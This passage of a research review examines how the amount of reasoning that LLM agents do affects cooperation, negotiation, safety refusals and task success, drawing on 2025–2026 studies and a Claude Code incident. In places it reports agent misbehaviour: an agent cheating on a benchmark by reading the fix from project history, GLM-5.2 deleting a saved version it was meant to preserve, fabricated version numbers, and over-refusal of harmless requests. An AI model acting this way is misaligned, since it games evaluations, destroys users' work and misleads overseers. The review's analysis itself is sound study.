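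Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested four families of model in short economic games. In their public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep 100 points or put them into a common pot, which is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes gets 50 points back and gives 50 to each of the other three. Each player therefore does best by keeping the points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same conflict between two players. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give away. Each model played each game 100 times.

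| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: paid in | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

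Only the Claude row compares the same model with and without thinking. Of the three families that initially cooperated, Claude shows by far the smallest fall in cooperation in the first two games. Thinking did have some effect, as Claude gave away about a fifth less in the dictator game. But even one row out of four is enough to cast doubt on the idea that thinking time alone explains the collapse in cooperation from GPT-4o to o1.

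In another test, Li and Shirado had one model, GPT-4o, break the public goods decision into steps and work through them before choosing. Without the steps, it contributed 96% of the time. That rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with 15, so most of the drop came with the first few steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one list of five ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model following that instruction will probably keep its money however long it deliberates.

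Keeping the money isn't necessarily a mistake. In a single anonymous round it earns more for the player, and some principals would want exactly that from an agent. The cost appears when such agents meet each other. In a ten-round version, o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they shared a group, because it lived off GPT-4o's contributions. But groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. Assistants that hold firm over a delivery date have the same problem. (The prompt did not reveal that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain. An agent dealing with a regular supplier would have more reason to protect the relationship.)

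*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game in which players could also enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined a group with or without sanctions, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group. Members of the group with sanctions then had another 20 tokens, and could spend one token to take three from another member or give another member one. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free-rode.

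The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens a round on average, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2 respectively. This agrees with Li and Shirado's findings. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran one reasoning model, o3-mini, at three effort levels, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

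The agents' average payoff fell as effort rose, from 43.7 tokens a round to 41.5 and then 37.0, which is less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Punishment is the most likely reason. The agents handed out 0.22 punishments for every reward at low effort and 0.88 at high effort. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, the one spent and the three taken away. More effort seems to have increased both generosity and punishment. This is weak evidence, because the budget allowed only one run at high effort, and in that run the agents mostly contributed either nearly everything or nearly nothing. Still, it doesn't support the claim that more thinking makes a given model more selfish.

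### Newer models choose whom to cooperate with

The models in both of those studies are old by the standards of late 2026. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer ones that have it (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other gets 2.

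The partners followed scripts. A generous partner rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the other side cooperating and exploited it the rest of the time. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and its avatar's facial expression, for 18 conditions in all.

The newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds and the older ones in 43% to 57%, so the 2025 collapse did not recur. The newer models also cooperated selectively, 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. This is roughly what a principal would want from an agent that has to keep good suppliers and resist bad ones.

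In the last round, when a player has no future cooperation to lose, Claude always cooperated with a generous partner and GPT-5.2 always defected. A supplier that knew which model it was dealing with could plan for this, for instance by requiring GPT-5.2 to meet its obligations before the final exchange. Both are reasoning models, so knowing that an agent is one does little to help an operator predict how it will behave when the relationship is nearly over.

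This comparison between generations has the usual weakness, and the prompts also differed. The researchers asked the newer models to explain every decision, but left explanations out of the main runs with the older models because asking for them can change behaviour. Some of the difference between the generations may come from the request for explanations.

de Melo and colleagues did try reducing the newer models' thinking, but only in a much easier game. In the harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, so nothing pulls the other way. The older models still cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were copying their partner. The newer ones cooperated every time. With thinking effort at its minimum, and one game per model in each condition, they kept cooperating except in a single game, where Claude defected in the fifth round after its partner had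 refused to cooperate four times running. A few of GPT-5.2's explanations also became less accurate.

Most of the improvement therefore remained with very little thinking, which suggests that it came from training. But an agent hardly needs to think when one option is always better. The researchers did not repeat the low-effort test in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is more to think about, and they write that someone still needs to test one fixed model at a range of reasoning budgets.

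### One negotiator at three effort levels

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this for a supply contract. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, but the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, which the other side accepts or rejects. GPT-5.2 played both sides in 720 negotiations, 240 at each effort level.

| | Low | Medium | High |
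|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.95 | 2.68 | 2.53 |
| Share of possible value captured, ignoring delay | 97.2% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Share captured after discounting for delay | 70.7% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Buyer's share of the value | 41.4% | 37.9% | 36.5% |

Discounting means that each side's profit shrinks by a fixed factor for every extra round. A profit of $\pi$ agreed in round $\tau$ counts as

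$$\pi\,\delta^{\,\tau-1},$$

where $\delta$ measures that side's patience. With $\delta = 0.9$, a $1,000 profit agreed in the third round counts as $810. With $\delta = 0.4$, it counts as $160. The experiment used both of these values and 0.7, so saving even a fraction of a round could be worth a good deal.

More thinking led the agents to agree sooner, but it did not clearly improve their contracts. The differences in undiscounted value and in the buyer's share were small enough to be due to chance. Raising effort from medium to high brought no statistically significant gain on any measure, so most of the benefit came from raising it above the lowest setting.

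The benefit also depends on measuring delay in rounds, because these agents faced no penalty for time spent thinking within a round. Their high-effort negotiations took about 14% fewer rounds than the low-effort ones, so they would take longer by the clock if a high-effort turn took over 17% longer than a low-effort one. A higher effort level can make a model's reasoning several times longer, so the same agents might well have done worse by thinking harder against a real deadline.

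Across the nine models that Liang and Xu tested, the strongest took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the undiscounted value (98.9% against 91.0%). An operator who had looked only at this comparison would have wrongly predicted that more thinking leads to longer bargaining. When one good model thought harder, it bargained for less time.

The study also counted contracts in which one side accepted a loss although its instructions forbade it. The weakest models did this in 19.2% of cases, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest, which include GPT-5.2, never. Raising GPT-5.2's effort above its medium setting therefore couldn't reduce these errors. These are also the easiest bad contracts to catch, since a few lines of code outside the model can check whether a price covers the cost. That check wouldn't detect other problems, such as a batch of chairs that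 fails a fire standard.

### Harm that a model has to piece together

Some commitments are bad because of facts that look harmless separately, like the foam grade and the fire standard, so an agent has to combine them to see the problem. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested a similar skill on safety questions. They split each harmful request into fragments that did not state the whole request. They gave a model the fragments, sometimes scattered through a long, unrelated text, and asked a neutral question that it could answer only by combining them.

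When the text contained the harmful request in full, the 15 tested models gave a safe response at least 95% of the time on average. When the models had to assemble the request from fragments, the average fell to 55% for short inputs and 42% for the longest. Assembly itself wasn't the difficulty, since one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, reconstructed harmless requests from similar fragments in nearly every case.

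Varying the effort setting of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, made a big difference to how often its responses were safe:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments alone | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| Fragments in the longest texts | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| Average reported by Fu and colleagues | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |

(The 27.0% looks slightly too low. The test used three lengths of text, and 72% and 12% would bring the average to 28% even if the model had never responded safely at the middle length.)

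gpt-oss-20b's reasoning suggests why effort helped. At low effort, the reasoning averaged 311 characters, and in 73% of cases the model combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful. At high effort, it averaged 3,884 characters, and this failure fell to 13%. Fu and colleagues suspect that assembling the request and judging it compete for the same limited reasoning budget. Here too, the first increase mattered most. Moving from low to medium effort raised the share of safe responses from 7% to 60%, while doubling the reasoning from there raised it only to 76%.

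This is the best evidence in these experiments that a very low effort setting can be dangerous, but it has two gaps. The automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful aim, so botched or incomplete answers counted as safe. The effort test also used only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more of everything.

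### Decisions that thinking rarely changes

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured both kinds of error. They gave four open-weight models 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones, with thinking on and off. They collected 32 responses to each request in each mode and took the majority outcome, refusal or compliance.

Switching thinking on left that outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. None of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three became more willing to comply with requests in general, and the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, became more inclined to refuse them. That model belongs to the same family as the models in the effort test by Fu and colleagues, so part of the improvement they found may be a broad shift towards refusal.

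Ri and colleagues then looked at when the models settled on an outcome. They trained a simple classifier to predict the final response from a model's internal state at the first thinking token. After adjusting for the balance of refusals and compliance, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and had the model respond eight times from each. By a fifth of the way through, the eight responses mostly agreed. In some traces, the reasoning appeared to switch from refusing to complying or back, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no measurable effect on the response. Making a model think past its natural stopping point didn't change the pattern.

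If purchasing decisions worked like this, requiring at least 4,000 tokens of thinking would mainly produce justification for a choice already made. That may be too pessimistic, because these models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters and most of the requests presumably made their purpose fairly plain. Ri and colleagues mention similar research on reasoning problems, in which a model's early internal state often predicts its answer to an easy question but much less often to a hard one.

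That could reconcile the two safety studies. Thinking seems to help when it can reveal something that was not apparent at the start, such as what scattered pieces of information mean together. It does little when the model is only weighing what it has already taken in. The hotel group's agent probably won't change its conclusion by thinking longer about whether $92 is a good price for a chair, but it might if it compares the specification with the fire standard.

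Prompting a model to be careful midway through its reasoning is not an easy substitute. Ri and colleagues tested several ways of inserting safety reminders into a model's reasoning. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, one method cut compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 32.5%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21.2% to 44.9%. A purchasing agent with a similar reminder might avoid the bad chairs but also miss many good orders, much as GPT-4o dropped authorised tasks in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests.

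### What shorter reasoning does to caution

Training models to be brief raises the same question from the other direction. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models whose reasoning had become shorter with the originals. They tried more methods on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, than on any other model. The second column in this table comes from a test in which the model can use tools to carry out a harmful task in several steps, so lower scores are better in that column.

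| Version of Qwen3-8B | Refused harmful requests | Completed harmful agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| L1, trained to match a stated length (two variants) | 58.0–58.8% | 61.3–61.7% |
| Told to be concise | 63.0% | 52.0% |
| TokenSkip, which removes tokens from the reasoning | 65.3% | 54.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' own method, which also trains for safety | 65.0% | 55.4% |

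L1 did worst on both measures and had also lost the most accuracy in the mathematics comparison. On a different model with 8 billion parameters, however, the method Zeng and colleagues designed raised refusals from 71.5% to 82.2%. They conclude that whether shortening does harm depends on how the developer does it. The results support this, but they also show that a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss a loss of caution.

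Of these methods, instructing the model to be concise comes closest to testing the effect of less thinking alone, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. On Qwen3-8B, the instruction lowered refusals by almost 6 points, but the model also completed fewer harmful agent tasks. Refusals barely changed on two smaller models.

A further test used questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text, and measured how often the model admitted this. An agent needs much the same ability to recognize that it lacks a crucial fact and should let an offer lapse. Brevity training with L1 reduced the rate of admission from 51.0% to about 35% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but raised it slightly in Qwen3-8B, from 75.8% to between 76.2% and 79.0%.

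*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to make models use less memory by storing their parameters less precisely, deleting some of them, or compressing the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps as it writes. None of these methods deliberately shortens the thinking, so the study is less relevant to this debate than its title suggests and can't show the effects of thinking less.

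Yang and colleagues show how a safety score can mislead. Several of the techniques made models produce less harmful responses to attacks, but rarely by making them refuse more often. The models tried to comply and failed because they had become worse at reasoning. With one small model, compressing the record of earlier tokens cut the average harm rating on a six-point scale from 2.92 to 0.78, but it also cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 47% to 20%. Similarly, if a purchasing agent signed fewer bad contracts after an operator raised its effort level, it might be choosing better, or it might be missing so many deadlines that it signed fewer contracts of any kind.

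### Length, content and a missing experiment

None of these studies both varies a model's effort and measures regret over commitments it can't undo. Regret here means how much worse off the principal is than if the agent had made the best available choice. The supply-chain experiment varies effort in a negotiation, but its contracts have no hidden defects or later consequences. The games contain no documents to check, and a refusal in a chat is easy to reverse.

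Based on this indirect evidence, extra thinking appears to make an agent more likely to notice a problem that emerges only when it combines several facts, and to help it reach agreement in fewer rounds. The largest gains come just above the lowest thinking setting. Extra thinking has not reliably produced better terms, and in some tests agents that thought more also punished partners more, shared less or refused more harmless requests. $\Delta p$ is probably well above zero for a contract with a damaging clause on page 60, and close to zero when the first screen shows everything the agent needs to decide.

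What the agent thinks about may matter more than how long it thinks. GPT-4o stopped sharing after a handful of reasoning steps that included considering its own interests, and ten more steps made little difference. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues classified the reasons agents gave and found that agents that sustained cooperation appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than agents that drifted into free-riding. The free-riders more often cited the textbook equilibrium. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's stated reasons may not be what drove its choice. The fixed checks that worked well in Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's tests also specified what the agent had to establish before acting.

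For the chairs, using 500 tokens to find the fire certificate would help more than using 5,000 on the supplier's bargaining position. A model with room for only two sentences still can't both gather the facts and judge them. But a minimum that specified only a number of tokens would let the agent use them all on the price.

To test directly whether longer thinking helps, researchers could give one model a series of purchases that it can't cancel, hide a defect in the documents for some of them, and run the series at each effort level. They would count the bad offers it accepted and the good ones it declined or let lapse. To separate the effect of how long the model thinks from the effect of what it thinks about, they could repeat the series with an instruction to look for reasons the purchase might be a mistake, while keeping the number of reasoning tokens roughly constant.

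The experiment would need to be fairly large. If low effort got 97% of purchases right and high effort 99%, as in the earlier invented example, researchers would need about 760 purchases at each effort level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. With 240 trials per level, the number of negotiations Liang and Xu ran, they would probably miss it.

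## Can agents and operators judge when to slow down?

A fixed minimum of deliberation would be unnecessary if operators chose suitable effort settings, or if agents slowed down on their own before a risky commitment. In early 2026, Anthropic had to reverse an effort setting that it had tested and announced to users.

### A default that lasted 34 days

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added Claude Opus 4.6 in February with effort set to high. Some users complained that the model thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" and much less delay on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default on 4 March.

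Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and a visible effort selector to remind them that they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the switch to medium, which it now calls the wrong tradeoff.

Anthropic had announced the new default in a dialog box, but Nolan (2026) reports complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that the company had not highlighted it, and adds that customers on some plans of related products couldn't change the setting. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, defended the default on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. One user replied that they had noticed the change only when quality collapsed, and had lost about a day of work. Some users suspected that Anthropic had made the change to save scarce computing power. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power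 users* (2026) reports that the company denied this.

Two other mistakes made the problem harder to diagnose. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the reasoning was cleared again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug was not caught by human reviews, automated reviews or several kinds of test, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to write no more than 25 words between actions. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

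For a purchasing agent, the bug could be worse than a low effort setting. The agent might work out on Monday that the chairs need a fire certificate, lose that reasoning, and sign on Tuesday without it. Requiring a minimum amount of thinking just before signing would help only if the agent happened to think of the certificate again.

All of this evidence comes from coding, where people can usually undo a bad edit, and none of it involved binding commitments. Operators also get quick feedback in coding because programmers see bad results within hours and complain loudly, yet the reversal still took almost five weeks. A hotel group might not learn that its chairs are unsuitable until a fire inspection months later. The episode shows that an operator can correct itself once complaints arrive, but also that much depends on who picks the default, since most users keep it.

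### High effort, no reasoning

Even at a high effort setting, a model may not think at a given step, because adaptive thinking lets it vary how much it thinks from turn to turn. Cherny read five high-effort sessions that a user had reported. The turns in which Claude made something up, such as a software version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that the model was giving some turns too little thought and suggested a setting that forces a fixed thinking budget.

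Five sessions that a user reported because they went badly can't show how often this happens. One user found that the fix made a huge difference, but another soon had similar failures. Still, the error is plausible. Stating a version number looks like a simple step, so the model may skip the thinking in which it would have noticed that it needed to look the number up. An agent could likewise skip thinking before it accepts an offer for 400 chairs, which also looks like a simple step.

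### What extra effort buys

A customer can rarely tell whether a model's extra effort was worth paying for, even afterwards. Sun and colleagues compare this effort to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair, where the owner can see that the car runs but not whether it needed all that work. They ran eight models on the same tasks at several effort levels to see how each would have done with more or less effort. Two of their four benchmarks, with 30 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, needed only a single reply to each question. The other two gave agents longer jobs, with 89 command-line tasks and 44 repairs to real software.

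Higher effort usually raised the average share of tasks solved. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the command-line tasks at low effort and 71% at xhigh. But on tasks that every level solved, higher effort only raised the cost, by as much as 42 times, as mentioned earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for software repairs that every level solved rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because the agent took about twice as many steps and reread a growing record at each one.

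The bill doesn't include the user's time. Sun and colleagues priced that time at the average American wage of $33.54 an hour and found that waiting made up 58% to 98% of the total cost of agent tasks. This helps explain why Anthropic cared so much about delay. A purchasing agent often works while its principal does something else, so waiting should cost less unless an offer is about to expire.

Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money either. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost over four times as much. An agent that doesn't think first may act more, which is a problem if some of the actions are binding.

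Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on the command line, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. That could easily be luck, because each agent task ran only once per level. If all 89 tasks had a 90% chance of success at both levels, the second run would on average lose eight tasks and gain eight. Sun and colleagues examined data with four runs per task and found reversals at about the rate expected by chance. These losses are therefore weak evidence that more effort does harm. They do show that a single run at high effort can fail on a task the agent has solved before, which matters for binding commitments because the agent gets only one run.

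There is better evidence that effort changes how an agent works. In the original software test, the correct repair was often still in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its low-effort score under those restrictions. Much of the apparent benefit of thinking harder had come from finding an existing answer. This is cheating on a benchmark, but searching harder would be useful when a hotel group's agent needs to find an existing fire certificate.

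Agents set to higher effort also checked their work more, though not always for the right thing. On one task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort setting. At its maximum setting it did more checking, but it rewrote a project's history and deleted a saved version it was supposed to preserve.

### Starting low and trying again

Sun and colleagues also had the models choose their own effort level after reading the task description. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. This suggests that models are poor at judging difficulty in advance, but the test was narrow. The prompt asked for the lowest level that would still solve the task, and the models were usually running at low effort when they chose. A purchasing agent would also have to judge what a mistake would cost, which the prompt didn't mention.

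In the proposed remedy, naïve laddering, the agent first tries the task at its lowest effort level, and something outside the model checks the result. If the result fails, the agent starts again at its highest level. Compared with always using the highest level, laddering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the command-line tasks from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. It matched or improved the success rate for every model on every benchmark.

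Part of that improvement comes simply from having a second attempt. Sun and colleagues separated the two effects with 113 longer software tasks:

| Two attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering is thus a way to save money, and two careful attempts still succeed slightly more often.

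Retrying at high effort after a failed check doesn't work for a commitment that binds before anyone can check it. If the hotel's agent accepts the chairs at low effort and an inspector later finds that they fail the fire standard, the group already owes $36,800. A second attempt at high effort would produce a better decision, but too late to decline the offer. The method does suit the $40 lamp, because the buyer can return it.

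The harness could instead check a draft of the order before sending it, but laddering is then only as good as the check. Take the invented accuracies from earlier, where low effort gets 3% of purchases wrong and high effort 1%. If the check catches a share $r$ of the bad drafts, and the second attempt always corrects them, the remaining error rate is

$$3\% \times (1 - r),$$

which is below 1% only when $r$ is more than two-thirds. A check that compares the price and quantity with the principal's limits would miss unsuitable foam entirely. Time is also a problem. An attempt of 500 tokens followed by one of 3,000 takes 35 seconds at 100 tokens a second, and the offer lasts 30.

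### Do models think harder when more is at stake?

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this. It gave the model exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with one token allowance for the whole exam. In one version, the model could see how many points each question was worth, from 1 to 15, assigned at random. A model trying to maximise its score should have spent more tokens on the questions worth more points.

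The seven models that Fan and colleagues tested hardly gave more reasoning to more valuable questions. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between a question's value and the reasoning it received was 0.00 in exams with 5 questions, 0.04 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models gave no reasoning to about half the questions. When Fan and colleagues put the hardest and least valuable questions first, two DeepSeek-V4 models still followed the printed order, and their scores dropped by 16 to 19 points.

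When told to plan their token allowance wisely, most models spread their tokens over more questions but did not focus them on the questions worth the most points. An operator who writes "think carefully about important purchases" in an agent's instructions might get a similar result. However, losing exam points is a weak substitute for losing $50,000, and none of the seven models is among the strongest available.

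Stronger models also have trouble dividing a budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and gave its main results for six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models worked on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with a single budget for each set equal to 20% or 80% of what the model normally used on such sets. Half of the tests limited the tokens the model could write, and the other half limited the actions an agent could take with tools. The researchers also ran every problem separately at several budget levels and calculated which division of the shared budget would have solved the most problems.

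That ideal division beat the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons. With the tight budget and no tools, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 solved an average of 0.60 programming problems per set, compared with 1.88 under the ideal division. But the ideal division relies on hindsight. It is also the best combination found in noisy results, with five runs per problem at each level, so its score is probably somewhat higher than any real strategy could achieve.

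Splitting the budget equally is a more modest standard, but it also relies on some hindsight, because a problem counts as solved if any recorded success would have fitted within a sixth of the budget. With the looser budget and no tools, the equal split beat the models' own division for four of the six models according to the paper's results section, or three according to its abstract. With the tight budget, equal shares could be very small, and GPT-5.5 would have had only six tokens for each abstract problem.

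With the tight budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used up the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, they more often gave up after making partial progress. Four models changed their approach in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs with tools, while GPT-5.5 and Hy-3 never did.

Wang and colleagues then required three agents to look briefly at every problem before doing more work on any of them. Programming scores rose for all three, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's went from 2.60 to 4.10. The rule sometimes lowered scores in the other two subjects. The researchers' explanation is that running a program gives clear feedback, while a quick look at a mathematics problem gives little indication of whether more work will help. By the same logic, a required step before a purchase is most useful when it establishes a definite fact, such as whether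 a fire certificate exists.

### Agents that don't buy the missing fact

Finding such a fact may cost money, and agents also misjudge when to spend it. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget for actions in each task, so it tests how agents spend on evidence and doesn't limit thinking directly. A keyword search costs 18 units, a deep research tool 260 and asking a person 520.

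In 115 of the tasks, an agent could find the answer only through deep research, and all the steps together required about 322 units. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 202, 370 or 644 units, so the two larger budgets were sufficient. The model used deep research in none of these tasks with the smallest budget, in one with the middle budget and in three with the largest. In most runs it used no tools.

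Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. On 72 tasks where a cheap search was sufficient, it bought deep research 1.4% of the time with the small and middle budgets and 19.4% with the largest. Wu and colleagues sum up the problem as "Budget compliance is not budget conditioning," meaning that an agent can stay within its budget without using it to guide its decisions.

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average cost of the three agents in that part of the benchmark, so an operator who looked only at spending would have rated it the best, but it also had the highest cost per success. In the main test, it declined to answer 45 of the 115 research tasks for lack of evidence, which in a purchase would be much safer than guessing. Because two of the agents failed in opposite ways, telling both to spend more, or both to spend less, would have helped one and made the other worse. This difference matters more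 than the exact rates, since these models are no longer the newest and each did every task only once per budget.

### Models that match thinking to difficulty

Some models adjust how long they think to the difficulty of the task. *TuringSpace* (2026) compares ten models on interactive visual puzzles. At medium effort, the models that succeeded most often tended to use fewer thinking tokens on average. The stronger models concentrated their thinking on the harder puzzles, while the weaker models thought almost as long about easy puzzles as about hard ones. If this holds more widely, better models may need less supervision of how long they think. In R³-Bench, however, a general measure of capability did not predict how well a model divided its thinking budget.

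Training can also directly teach a model when to think longer. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each reply by choosing between no thinking, short thinking and long thinking. A separate limit on length kept the three modes distinct. After training, the model was more accurate in its brief modes than in its long one because it used the brief modes for easy problems and the long mode for hard ones.

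Both results concern difficulty, which is a poor guide to what a bad purchase would cost.

### Training against a clock

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can learn when to stop thinking. Most agents learn in environments where nothing changes until they act, whether they think for 200 tokens or 20,000. Schneider and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in two video games that kept running while it thought: Frogger, where the player crosses lanes of traffic, and Snake, where the player steers a snake towards food and away from obstacles.

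The training has three parts:

1. The game advances each time the model has generated a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. If it has, the game carries out the move. Otherwise, the game goes on without one, and a car may hit the frog.
2. After each advance, the harness inserts the new state of the game into the model's unfinished reasoning. The model can then drop a plan that the traffic has overtaken.
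3. The clock starts slowly and speeds up during training, so the model can learn to play well before it has to play fast.

The researchers measure time in tokens. For a run that ends at 50 tokens per advance, the interval at training step $n$ is

$$\Delta_n = 1600 \times \rho^{\lfloor n/40 \rfloor}, \qquad \rho = \left(\frac{50}{1600}\right)^{40/640} \approx 0.805.$$

The model therefore starts with 1,600 tokens per advance. This interval shrinks by about a fifth every 40 steps, to 1,288, then 1,037 and so on, until it reaches 50 at step 640.

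The model has to learn from rewards when further thinking is worth the risk, because the procedure does not specify how long to think. A run that ends in a collision earns a lower reward than one in which the frog reaches the other side, whether the frog moved into a car or sat still for too long.

When the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50, the model's reward fell by 18% on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 31% on a task held out of training. A model trained without a clock lost at least 97% of its reward. Another comparison model, trained with a hard cap on each stretch of reasoning so that it always had to move in time, lost 43% on the familiar tasks and 54% on the new one.

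The three models failed in different ways. These are the results for the held-back Frogger task, a round trip through the traffic, at 50 tokens per advance:

| How the model trained | Acted too late | Made a bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a clock | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hard cap on reasoning | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| With the real-time method | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

An operator faces a similar choice between letting the agent think freely, which risks missing the offer, and capping its thinking, which risks a wrong answer delivered on time. Here, training a model under time limits worked far better than either option.

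Each part of the training helped. On the familiar Snake tasks at the same speed, the model without a clock earned 2% of the possible reward. Training in a moving game raised that to 55%, adding updates during the reasoning raised it to 60%, and gradually speeding up the clock raised it to 85%. The updates helped more at slower speeds. They would also help a purchasing agent, which could learn mid-reasoning that the supplier had changed the price or withdrawn the offer.

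This is a good reason to doubt that agents will always need someone else to set their pace. However, Schneider and colleagues tested one small model in two simple games, and they acknowledge they can't say how far the results generalise. Their method also requires control over the environment's clock during training, which a developer could have in a simulated market but not in a real one.

The games also give faster feedback on both kinds of error than commerce does. A frog that waits too long or moves too soon is hit by a car within a few turns, so the model gets thousands of clear examples of both errors. In a purchase, a missed deadline is obvious at once, but a bad contract may take months to show. An agent trained on short simulated deals would get plenty of practice at being on time and little at noticing that a deal was bad. To teach both, the simulation would have to continue through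 the fire inspection and penalize the agent for the closed rooms.

Unlike the traffic in Frogger, a supplier also has something to gain from hurrying the agent. If the agent has learned to think less whenever it has less time, the supplier would have a reason to set shorter deadlines. To prevent this, a developer could train the agent with counterparts that invent urgency, and reward the agent for letting their offers lapse.

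## What slower agents lose in markets and timed negotiations

Requiring a minimum amount of deliberation makes an agent slower. Missing one 30-second offer does little harm if another follows, but an agent that always replies 40 seconds late could lose orders to faster rivals or run out of time in every negotiation. Experiments in simulated markets, timed negotiations and games give some idea of how large those losses are.

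### A market where the first reply usually won

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. Assistant agents shopped for customers, and service agents sold for restaurants or contractors. An assistant searched for businesses, asked them questions, received order proposals and paid for the one it chose. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase was

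$$U = V \times F - P,$$

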